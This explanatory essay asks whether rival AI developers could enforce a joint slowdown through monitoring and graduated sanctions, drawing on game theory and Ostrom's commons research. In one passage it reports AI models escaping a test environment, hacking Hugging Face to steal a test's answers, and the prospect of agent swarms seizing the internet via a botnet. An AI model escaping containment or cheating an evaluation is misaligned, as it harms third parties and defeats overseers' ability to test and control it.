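# Cheap Automated Monitoring and Cooperative Restraint among AI Developers

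## Why AI developers find it hard to slow down together

Mutual restraint among AI developers is an arrangement in which rival companies or states each slow, limit or pause the growth of their AI models' capabilities, on condition that the others do the same. A government or an international body could in principle impose it. Studies of shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems suggest another route. Some of these have lasted for centuries because their users monitor one another with little effort and punish breaches with penalties that start small and increase. AI can now do much of the monitoring that used to need people, so AI developers might be able to hold one another to an agreement without an outside enforcer.

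The parties to such a bargain would be the frontier developers, the companies and state programmes that build the most capable AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which compete with Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. All of them depend on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. They also depend on researchers and engineers, though AI is taking over a good part of that work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This may lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

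A developer can show restraint by pausing the training of new models, accepting a cap on the compute used in a training run, keeping a finished model from the public until it passes safety tests, or limiting how much of its research it hands over to AI. Most people in the industry who called for restraint in 2026 wanted something milder than a stop. They called it pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety work allows, whereas racing means advancing as fast as possible. Dean Ball, who signed a petition for pacing in July, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a comment by Ball reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

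### The calls for restraint in 2026

In January, at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society and that it would take some coordination. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer more time. When the interviewer remarked that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement with them. He worried less about his commercial rivals. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he argued, according to the forum's transcript, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out. On another panel, someone asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every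 company and country joined in, and he answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

Calls for a slowdown grew in the summer. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing, and it promised to bring together governments, researchers and rival companies to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Some outsiders saw this as business strategy. In a comment quoted by Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train". On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking.

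A week later employees of the leading companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually drew 1,386 signatures. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The petition says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not ask any company to slow down now. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

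OpenAI itself similarly said, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. Noahpinion noted that the signatories left much implicit. Their request makes sense only if companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and an option to slow down is a good remedy. Signing is also easy, since it binds neither the signer nor the employer to anything.

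In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons to slow down. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling strong ones, but that an extra year or two of work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, could now greatly reduce the danger.

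His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
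3. The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments, so far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei ranked possible deals by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He did not propose a halt, but said companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe. Compliance with that standard is hard to check. An inspector can count chips against a cap, but whether a company took adequate time is a judgement, and rivals may judge it differently.

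*Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development* (Chen, 2026) covered the essay on 12 September, and support came within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow suit. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, also said AI development needed to slow. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026). His co-founder Shane Legg thought the idea was worth considering but said everyone still had to discuss how to carry it out, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

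AI developers have agreed on a direction without agreeing to limit the pace of development. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for legislation that would include speed limits, though he still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

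### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Both Axios and Transformer described the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A small payoff table can show whether that description fits. Two developers, A and B, each choose to hold back or race. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, x |
| A races | x, 0 | 1, 1 |

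The numbers are invented, and their order matters more than their exact values. The two developers keep their relative positions whether both hold back or both race, but holding back gives them time for safety work. A developer that holds back alone loses customers and influence and is still affected by whatever its rival builds. The letter x is the payoff from racing while the other developer holds back.

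When x is 4, the table is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both held back.

When x is 2, the table describes an assurance game. A developer now does best by holding back if its rival holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2), but it still does best by racing if its rival races. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

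The executives' statements in 2026 fit either game. They preferred a joint slowdown to a joint race and thought it a mistake to slow down alone, and both hold in the table at either value of x. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would keep holding back if it knew its rivals were doing so and it could pull ahead unseen. Hassabis's "I think so" comes nearest to an answer, but it is easier to advocate a pause that everybody joins than to refuse to cheat on one.

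The value of x depends largely on how dangerous a developer thinks racing is. A company that expects to lose control of a rushed model gains little by being first with it. One that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or expects the leader to take most of the market, will put x higher. Developers may disagree about x, and this can lead even a worried one to race. If x is 2 for A and 4 for B, then B races whatever A does, and A's best reply is to race too. The severity of the limit also matters. Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A mild limit should also leave a cheater less to gain than a full stop would, because the honest developers keep making progress.

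Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, questioned whether the problem is so hard. She pointed out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge risk, and asked what would prevent four such capable people from agreeing to pause together and working out how to police it. She accepted that China's leader would have to join, but asked why he couldn't be reached. Her case is strong if the developers are in an assurance game, since a conversation may be enough to change what each side expects the other to do. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July petition for a similar reason, that it would help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge. Talk would not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still do better by racing.

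Promises are weak evidence even in an assurance game. A developer that means to race would still like its rival to hold back (2 rather than 1), so it has a reason to promise restraint either way. Suppose A puts the chance that B will really hold back at p. Holding back then earns A 3p on average, and racing earns xp + (1 − p). Holding back pays only if

p > 1/(4 − x).

If x is 2, A must think B is more likely than not to show restraint. If x is 2.5, the probability must be two in three, and if x is 2.9, about ten in eleven. If x is 3 or more, no probability is high enough. If A can see what B is doing, p may rise. If A can also spot a secret advance early and respond before the lead has grown, x falls.

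### The argument and what it assumes

The case for monitoring by the developers themselves uses terms from the study of the commons. A common-pool resource is hard to keep people out of, and each person's use leaves less for the others. Fish in the sea are an example, since nobody can fence off the sea and each boat's catch leaves fewer fish for the other boats. Monitoring means observing what the parties do, and verification means judging from those observations whether they keep the rules. For example, reading a data centre's electricity meter is monitoring, and concluding from the readings that its owner trained a larger model than the agreement allows is verification. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a rule, and graduated sanctions start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the breach. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party prefers to keep without an outside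 enforcer, given how the others will respond to a breach. In the table, this requires the expected response to push x below 3.

With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Long-lived commons hold because their users can watch one another cheaply and respond in proportion.
2. AI makes it cheap to watch AI developers.
3. Parties who are willing and allowed to respond can answer what they see in time.
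4. AI development resembles a commons in the respects that matter.

AI developers could therefore sustain mutual restraint without outside enforcement. If any of the premises is false, a law or a treaty with its own inspectorate might still bring about restraint, but someone other than the developers would have to enforce it.

The premise about long-lived commons is a claim about causes. For it to hold, monitoring and proportionate penalties must have helped forests and fisheries last, and comparable commons without them must fail more often. The presence of guards in lasting commons is not enough to show this, because people who already trust one another may find it easier to agree on guards. The argument also requires that cheaper monitoring would, by itself, make people comply who otherwise would not.

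AI can make monitoring developers cheap only if their work leaves machine-readable traces that track whatever the agreement limits. A count of chips is good evidence of the size of training runs but poorer evidence of how much research a company has handed to AI. Monitoring would also need a high detection probability, the chance of finding a breach within a stated time, and few enough false alarms that the parties keep trusting it. Access that proves compliance can also expose secrets that a rival could exploit, and developers will weigh this transparency-security trade-off as well as inspectors' wages.

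A breakout is a secret advance by one party while the others hold back. The response window is the time the others have to answer it before the gain is locked in. They must detect the breach, decide what to do and act within that window, which AI may shorten by speeding up research even as it speeds up detection. They also need a penalty they can bear to impose, and permission to impose it. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and will require government support. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can make its own models safer without asking anyone, while competitors who agree to limit their progress and punish a defector may need legal permission.

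AI development resembles a commons only if developers share something that each one's racing depletes, as fishing boats deplete a fish stock. This might be the time society has to prepare, or the margin of safety before some system does great harm. Other differences, such as the fact that fish breed and computer chips do not, matter only if they affect how well monitoring and proportionate penalties work. It matters more whether the developers are few, can recognise one another, and expect to deal with one another for years. They must also be able to recover from a single undetected breach, such as a rival's secret head start, as a fishing village can recover from a season of poaching.

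## How users of a commons watch and punish one another

The idea that people who share a resource can police themselves began as a reply to the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He imagined a pasture that anyone could use, where a herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all the gain from it, but all the herdsmen share the loss from the grass it wears down. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture gives out.

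In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom modeled Hardin's story of herders sharing a pasture as a prisoner's dilemma. Two herders each earn 10 if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Many writers after Hardin concluded that ruin could be prevented only by a government or by dividing the pasture into private plots. If a government fines every overgrazer 2, a herder who overgrazes while the other holds back earns 9, less than the 10 from holding back, and the problem seems to go away.

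It comes back if the government makes mistakes. Let d be the chance that it fines a herder who did overgraze, and f the chance that it fines one who did not. Against a neighbour who holds back, a herder now earns 10 − 2f by doing the same and 11 − 2d by overgrazing. Holding back pays only if

d − f > ½.

The condition is the same when the neighbour overgrazes. An official who is as likely to fine an innocent herder as to miss a guilty one must therefore judge more than three cases in four correctly for fines to deter overgrazing. A heavier fine would reduce the accuracy required, but innocent herders would pay more when fined by mistake. A distant official may not know enough to be this accurate, while herders who spend every summer on the same meadow might.

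Ostrom thought Hardin's reasoning was sound but applied to fewer places than people supposed. In *Reformulating the Commons*, Ostrom explained that the prediction of ruin assumes that anyone can enter and that users neither talk to one another nor try to change the rules. Jailed suspects in the prisoner's dilemma cannot change their situation, but villagers who share a commons can often meet and make rules. Hardin later made a narrower claim in an encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, writing that an "unmanaged commons" ends in ruin, which leaves open who should manage it.

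### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom gathered case studies by anthropologists, historians and others, and picked out commons whose users had made and policed their own rules for a long time. The youngest of these institutions was more than a century old and the oldest more than 1,000 years. She looked for particular rules that they had in common and found none, since each place had fitted its rules to its own land, water and customs. What she found instead were eight more general features, which she called design principles:

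1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Limits on use suit local conditions and the labour, materials or money that users owe.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The monitors, who check the resource and its users, are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Rule-breakers are likely to face graduated sanctions, which depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.
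6. Users and their officials can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own institutions.
8. In larger systems, small groups belong to bigger ones, and each level does its share of the work.

Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that a commons needs every item on it. She chose these cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show by themselves how often commons with the same features fail. Later researchers tested that with statistics and experiments. A later, more loosely worded version of the list, the table *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, requires only that monitors be "at least partially" accountable.

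Arguments that users of a commons can do without outside enforcers can easily overlook the users' right to organise. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, about 200 fishers had rules that limited entry to certain families, and a national rule also barred newcomers. The villagers could not enforce their own rule, and a small group with influence over national officials kept the government from enforcing the national one. Much larger groups succeeded in the irrigated districts of eastern Spain, some of which had thousands of farms. Ostrom concluded from this that theories of collective action had paid too little attention to the role of government.

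### Four commons and their watchers

Monitoring takes a lot of effort when somebody has to make a special trip to do it, and very little when people notice breaches in the course of their ordinary work. Irrigation by turns is a clear example. The farmer finishing a turn would like a little more water, and the next farmer would like to start early. Because both are at the canal when the turn changes, each deters the other from cheating without spending any extra time on it.

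Farmers around Valencia have shared the Turia River under agreed rules since at least 1435, when 84 irrigators met in a monastery to approve a written set, and probably for centuries before that. Water usually goes down each channel from farm to farm in a fixed order. A farmer may take as much as his crops need, so long as he wastes none, but if he is not ready when the water arrives, he must wait for the next round. As his turn approaches, he therefore works near the canal, where he can see the neighbours ahead of him and the ditch-riders, the staff who patrol it.

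The ditch-riders work for the farmers. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land there. On one canal in the Middle Ages, the job went to whoever offered the lowest price, including staff, and the farmers split the bill in proportion to their irrigated land. On Thursday mornings the syndics sit as a water court outside a door of Valencia's cathedral. A farmer can bring a complaint there against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic. The hearings are public, and the parties have no lawyers. The court decides at once under the rules of the canal concerned, and that canal's syndic does not vote.

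The best record of the fines comes from Castellón, a district with a very similar system. The historian Thomas Glick studied its medieval fine books, which record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. About 42% involved taking water unlawfully, and the others involved harm to neighbours, such as flooding a road. The syndic kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser one-third, but this brought them little income because the fines were a few pennies at most, far below the permitted level. The amount varied with the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means.

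Ostrom used these books to estimate how often farmers stole water. She assumed that a full rotation took two weeks, which gave each of about 1,000 irrigators some 25 chances a year to steal. The books recorded about 200 thefts out of those 25,000 chances, or under 1%. The guards certainly missed some, but even four times as many thefts would make only about 3%. Her estimate that about one farmer in three had some encounter with a guard in any year is perhaps more telling, because it means news that the guards were at work reached everybody.

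Castellón did have a distant outside enforcer, the king's court. Glick told Ostrom that a farmer who cheated on a large scale or defied a ditch-rider ended up there.

In Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people, a rule of 1517 allowed each citizen to send to the shared summer pasture only as many cows as he could feed through the winter. Checking this took almost no effort, because the herdsmen had to count the cows as soon as they came up the mountain to work out each family's share of the summer's cheese. A local official fined anyone over the limit and kept half the money. These fines were substantial, unlike those in Castellón. The villagers shared out timber in a way that was just as hard to cheat. A forester marked the trees, teams of households cut them and piled the logs in roughly equal stacks, and a lottery decided who got which stack. Cutting was banned for the rest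 of the year, so anyone felling a tree then was plainly breaking the rules.

Japanese villages relied on closed seasons too. The political scientist Margaret McKean studied three, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, which held mountain forests and meadows in common. The mountain was closed except on set dates, so a patrol could treat anyone it found there as an offender without working out how much they had taken. Most villages hired "detectives" who rode through the commons every day in pairs. Some places treated this as one of the most honourable jobs a young man could have, some made all eligible men take turns, and one let anybody report an offender. When one village opened its reserve of winter fodder, each household sent one adult, and the cutters in each group moved across their strip in a line, swinging their sickles in step. They did this for safety, but it also kept anyone from slipping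 off to gather extra.

A detective who caught a minor offender could demand cash and sake and keep them. The offender also lost the harvest he had taken and had to pay the village a separate fine to get back his tools and horse. Fines ranged from very low to extremely high, and the worst offenders faced ostracism or banishment. Detectives did best just before opening day, when impatient neighbours entered early. A former detective in Hirano remembered coming upon thirty people, including heads of leading families, cutting poles for their vegetable plots because they thought the headman had set the date too late to save their crops. As a fine, the village had them make a gift to the school.

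For members of the *zanjeras*, farmers' irrigation societies on the island of Luzon in the Philippines, the hardest rules to bear concerned labour more than water. A federation of nine *zanjeras* shares a dam of bamboo, banana leaves, sand and rock about 100 metres long, which the river destroys every year, sometimes three or four times. Robert Siy, who studied the federation, found that working members owed an average of about 39 days of unpaid work in 1980 and missed only a little over two, an attendance rate of 94%. The societies divided the dam into seven sections, according to the size of the teams and the difficulty of the ground. Shirking was easy to see because each team could watch the others' progress, and the teams tried to outdo one another. In five of the nine societies, members paid every fine for absence in full, and only one society had serious trouble collecting.

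Many *zanjeras* compensated their officers with the use of plots at the far end of the canal, where water runs short first, so an officer who neglected the people downstream also risked leaving his own field short of water.

### Why anyone troubles to watch

Even easy monitoring takes some effort, and everyone gains from it whether or not they help. A group that makes rules to stop free-riding may therefore see its members free-ride on the policing, which is called the second-order problem. In the second chapter of *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom illustrates it with an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. If workers could keep a union going by shunning anyone who refused to join, Elster asked, what would a selfish worker gain by doing the shunning? Punishing is a burden on the punisher, while the benefit is spread over all the members, so each would rather leave it to the others.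 Rewarding those who punish raises the same problem, since somebody has to provide the rewards.

Ostrom also reduced a user's temptation to a simple comparison. Let C be what a farmer gains by keeping a rule on a given day, B what he gains by breaking it, and S the penalty if the guards catch him. When they catch every breach, he keeps the rule if

C > B − S.

If other users catch only a fraction p of breaches, a farmer who breaks the rule expects to lose only pS, where S is the penalty, so he has less reason to keep it. In a drought, stolen water could save a whole season's crop, which makes B, the gain from stealing, very large. In Castellón, S was a few pennies. If farmers had weighed only B against pS, most would have stolen water whenever it mattered, but evidently they did not.

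To explain this, Ostrom borrowed an idea from Margaret Levi, a political scientist who had asked why people pay taxes. Levi called paying taxes quasi-voluntary compliance because most taxpayers pay without being directly forced, but the state can coerce those it catches not paying. She argued that people comply willingly when they believe that the ruler will keep the bargain and that other taxpayers will pay their share, because they don't want to pay while others don't. In Levi's account, people are willing to say "I will if you will" only because some coercion assures them that others are paying too. Earlier theorists had treated this kind of conditional cooperation as an alternative to coercion.

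Levi's enforcer was normally a ruler, but Ostrom gave that role to the users themselves. Each user makes a contingent commitment, a promise to follow the rules except in dire emergencies, as long as the others affected make and keep the same promise. A farmer who thinks this way compares the long-run benefit of a working canal with what he would get if everyone grabbed what they could, instead of weighing the fine against the stolen water each time he is tempted to steal. He values a guard mainly for catching neighbours who break the rules.

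Users who think like this have their own reason to watch. A farmer needs to know whether others are keeping the rules to decide whether to go on keeping them himself, so he watches. Catching somebody benefits the whole group, but even if he catches nobody, he learns that he is not a fool for complying. Earlier theory had counted a patrol that caught nobody as pure loss. Ostrom added more ordinary incentives, such as the accuser's share of the fine, the detectives' sake, the respect due to a good guard and the threat of dismissal for a lazy one.

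Wanting to know how many others are cheating is a more convincing explanation for why farmers watch one another than for why they punish one another. Denouncing a thief teaches a farmer no more than noticing the theft did, and it may make him an enemy. Hired guards avoid this problem, but someone has to pay them, which creates a smaller free-rider problem. Valencia's farmers dealt with that by charging each farmer according to his land. The explanation also depends on information being scarce, since a farmer who could learn from gossip how many people were cheating would have less reason to watch.

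A commons can survive some cheating, and how much depends on the damage one cheat can do. Ostrom's field cases did not show the permanent collapse that follows a single breach in many theoretical models of repeated games. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village was taking wood from the commons against the rules, and nearly everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet, partly from sympathy and partly because they trusted that the trouble would pass, and the thieves tried not to take too much. The forest survived. In another village, Shiwa, a severe drought strongly tempted everyone, including the guards, to break the dikes for water, and a single break could do great harm to others. All the adult men patrolled together every night, watching one another, until the emergency was over.

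### Why the first fine is small

Suppose a guard catches a farmer stealing water for the first time. The theft stops, and the farmer learns that the guards do catch cheats, which makes it more likely that his neighbours are keeping the rules too. He learns this whether the fine is a few pennies or ruinous. His neighbours also hear about the theft, and where families farm side by side for generations, the damage to his reputation may hurt him more than the fine.

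Someone who has kept the rules for years and steals water once to save a crop will resent a heavy fine, and may see less reason to cooperate afterwards. Those who set the fines know that they could be in the same position next year. Small fines also make punishing easier for the guards, who in Castellón avoided making deep enemies of the farmers they had to deal with every week. Where guards sometimes accuse the wrong person, a small fine limits the harm.

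Glick read the low fines slightly differently, as a way to make a rigid rotation more flexible. Waiting for the next legal turn could occasionally cause a farmer serious losses, and a small fine let him take the water he needed and pay for it. The evidence from Castellón fits both this reading, in which the fine is close to a price, and Ostrom's, in which it is mainly a reminder.

When someone breaks the rules repeatedly, his neighbours can no longer blame bad luck, and if they let it pass, others may follow him. Ostrom expected them to raise the penalty at this point, as the Japanese codes did by taking the offender's past conduct into account. But a cheat who steals several times without being caught concludes that the guards are missing other people too, and steals more. As the canal or forest gets worse, his neighbours draw the same conclusion and comply less.

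Small fines did not stop everyone from reoffending. Two-thirds of the people fined in Castellón in a given year appear only once in that year's book, perhaps because one fine was enough or because they would not have reoffended anyway. Of the repeat offenders, 41% had two offences and about 12% had more than five. One man accused others of theft five times in 1486 and was himself accused thirteen times.

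A commons needs a serious penalty in reserve for some users. Some *zanjeras*, irrigation societies in the Philippines, had new members sign by-laws that let the society suspend or expel them and confiscate their land. Members took the threat seriously because many landless people in the district were competing for plots, so anyone who lost his would have had trouble finding another.

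## Evidence that monitoring and graduated sanctions sustain a commons

Ostrom drew her principles from commons that had lasted, but commons that collapsed may also have had guards and fines. Later researchers looked for failed commons, compared forests that people patrol with forests they don't, placed monitors in randomly chosen communities, and set up small artificial commons in the laboratory. Their results support monitoring more firmly than penalties and offer little evidence on whether penalties should start small.

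### Successes and failures compared

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, gathered 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles, including some that did not mention them. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive) and kept the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The nine studies that were theoretical arguments with little data averaged 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from people who reasoned about the principles without testing them.

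The reviewers also counted cases. From the detailed studies they drew 77 cases, each a place where one or more communities managed a shared resource such as a forest, fishery, pasture or irrigation system. They recorded whether it had succeeded over the long term or clearly failed, and which of Ostrom's features it had. Where a study was silent or unclear about a feature, they left the entry blank, so the number of usable cases varies from 22 to 63. They also split three of the principles into two parts. The counts work out as follows:

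| Feature | Successes among cases that had it | Successes among cases that lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear limits to the resource itself | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Limits on use that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to what users put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
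| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Quick, cheap local settlement of disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government does not challenge users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups belong to bigger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The presence of monitors, their accountability to users and graduated sanctions were all associated with success. About three in four commons with monitors succeeded, against one in seven without. Only one commons whose monitors were users, or answered to users, failed. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the review's figures are 0.59 for the presence of monitors, 0.79 for their accountability and 0.40 for graduated sanctions.

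Gautam and Shivakoti studied two forests in the hills of Nepal that illustrate why guards' accountability to forest users might matter. At Jylachitti the users hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel the local authorities paid the guards, users had no part in supervising them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. However, the municipality had also banned villagers from taking anything from the forest, even the leaf litter and fallen twigs that custom allowed them. Villagers may have taken too much timber more because they disliked the ban than because they distrusted the guards.

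The counts have other weaknesses. The reviewers relied on each author's judgment of whether a case was a success, and left out cases with unclear outcomes. An author who thinks guards work may be more likely to mention them when describing a village that did well. The features also tend to occur together, because a village that can agree on who its members are can probably agree on a guard too. Most studies left several features out, so the reviewers had to test each feature separately and could not tell which would still matter if the others were held constant.

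### The selection problem

Villages choose whether to have guards, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that protect the forest anyway. This can make guards look effective when they aren't. Suppose that guards make no difference, and that of 100 villages, 50 are close-knit and keep their forest 80% of the time, while 50 are quarrelsome and keep it 20% of the time. To hire a guard, villagers have to meet, collect money and agree on pay, so 40 of the close-knit villages have one but only 10 of the quarrelsome ones do. Then 34 of the 50 guarded forests survive (80% of 40 plus 20% of 10), compared with only 16 of the 50 unguarded ones.

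A researcher comparing the two groups would find success rates of 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points, even though the guards had no effect. In the review, the gap was 40 points for graduated sanctions and 62 points for the presence of monitors. The 62-point gap is larger than the one in this example, but villages that differed more sharply could also produce a gap that large.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. Agrawal and Yadama found that forests in the Kumaon Himalaya in India were in better condition the more months of the year a guard worked. In a sample of 48 irrigation systems, Bardhan found more cooperation in those with a guard. But among 95 community-managed forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found that those with guards were in worse condition. They attributed this to villagers hiring guards and imposing fines more often when a forest is already in trouble.

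Clark Gibson, John Williams and Ostrom studied 178 forest user groups in *Local Enforcement and Better Forests* (2005). Groups that monitored regularly tended to have forests that a forester judged to be in better condition, even after controlling for formal organisation, dependence on the forest and social capital, meaning trust and ties among members. Controlling for social capital helps address the concern that close-knit villages might both monitor more and have better forests for other reasons. But social capital is hard to measure well, and a group with a good forest has more reason to patrol it, so the forest's condition may partly explain the monitoring.

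In a 2010 study of 49 forest user groups in Ethiopia, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld had members play a game for money to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do. Levi and Ostrom had such people in mind when they described quasi-voluntary compliance. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests better, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrols.

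This is good evidence for Ostrom's explanation of why people monitor. It is weaker evidence that the patrols protected the trees, because people who cooperate when others do probably also cut less wood themselves. Living in a well-run group for years may also have taught people to cooperate.

Frances Cleaver's work on water in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe suggests that cooperation sometimes comes before monitoring and sanctions. People there would rather spend time reaching agreement than set up and impose penalties. The village that seemed best at managing its water also farmed successfully, cooperated in other activities and held lively social occasions, so its water rules probably don't explain its success.

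The effect of a voluntary programme is hard to measure because communities that join may already differ from those that don't. O'Garra et al. (2023) evaluated a national network of locally managed marine areas in Fiji using matching, which compares villages with similar recorded characteristics. Across 146 villages, joining the network improved participation, knowledge, management and financial support. Matching cannot remove unrecorded differences, such as how keen a village was to look after its reef. These improvements are also means to conservation, and may not lead to more fish.

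The right to organise, Ostrom's seventh principle, does not by itself give people the means or the motive to monitor a commons. Indonesia has been granting communities titles to forest land, and earlier research found less forest loss in a sample of early sites. As the programme spread, however, the two main kinds of title brought no overall reduction, according to *No aggregate deforestation reductions from rollout of community land titles in Indonesia*. Case studies suggested that many communities could not afford to monitor their land, or could not agree on rules and enforce them. Some may also have used the security of their new titles to clear land for cash crops.

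### Monitors assigned at random

Slough, Rubenson and colleagues ran randomized trials of community monitoring in six countries at once, using similar designs so that they could pool the results (*Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*). They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and collected the same data in 347 others. Random assignment makes close-knit and quarrelsome communities about equally common in both groups, so any later difference must come from the monitoring or from chance.

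| Country | Resource and main threat | Communities with and without new monitoring | Main measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater: drought and overuse | 80 and 40 | Electricity used by wells |
| China | Surface water: pollution by residents and industry | 80 and 80 | Pollutants in the water |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater: drought and overuse | 81 and 80 | Electricity used by wells, water quality |
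| Liberia | Forest: overcutting by residents | 60 and 60 | Deforestation |
| Peru | Forest: extraction by outsiders | 39 and 37 | Deforestation |
| Uganda | Forest: overcutting by residents | 60 and 50 | Deforestation, forest quality |

Outside organisations, usually non-profits, introduced the scheme, in most places through community workshops. They trained local people as monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. Residents received the findings through fliers or meetings, and in most countries the body in charge of the resource received them too.

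In five countries, at least 80% of the chosen communities monitored in every quarter. Monitoring reduced use of the resource and raised people's satisfaction with it and knowledge of it, all by modest amounts. Purohit, who summarised the trials in a brief, noted that the effects were largest where overuse was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, which the researchers measured by asking people about norms against harming the resource and their willingness to help protect it. Stewardship rose in Liberia and fell in Peru, which the researchers attributed to differences in existing institutions.

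The argument about AI developers requires that introducing monitoring make a difference by itself, and these trials are the most direct evidence on whether it does. The monitors could observe and report, but the scheme gave them no new power to fine anyone. Use still fell, so monitoring may do some good without added penalties. The improvement was small, though, and came after a single year, which is a short time for a forest. Somebody else paid the monitors, and nobody knows whether the communities would have continued monitoring with their own money.

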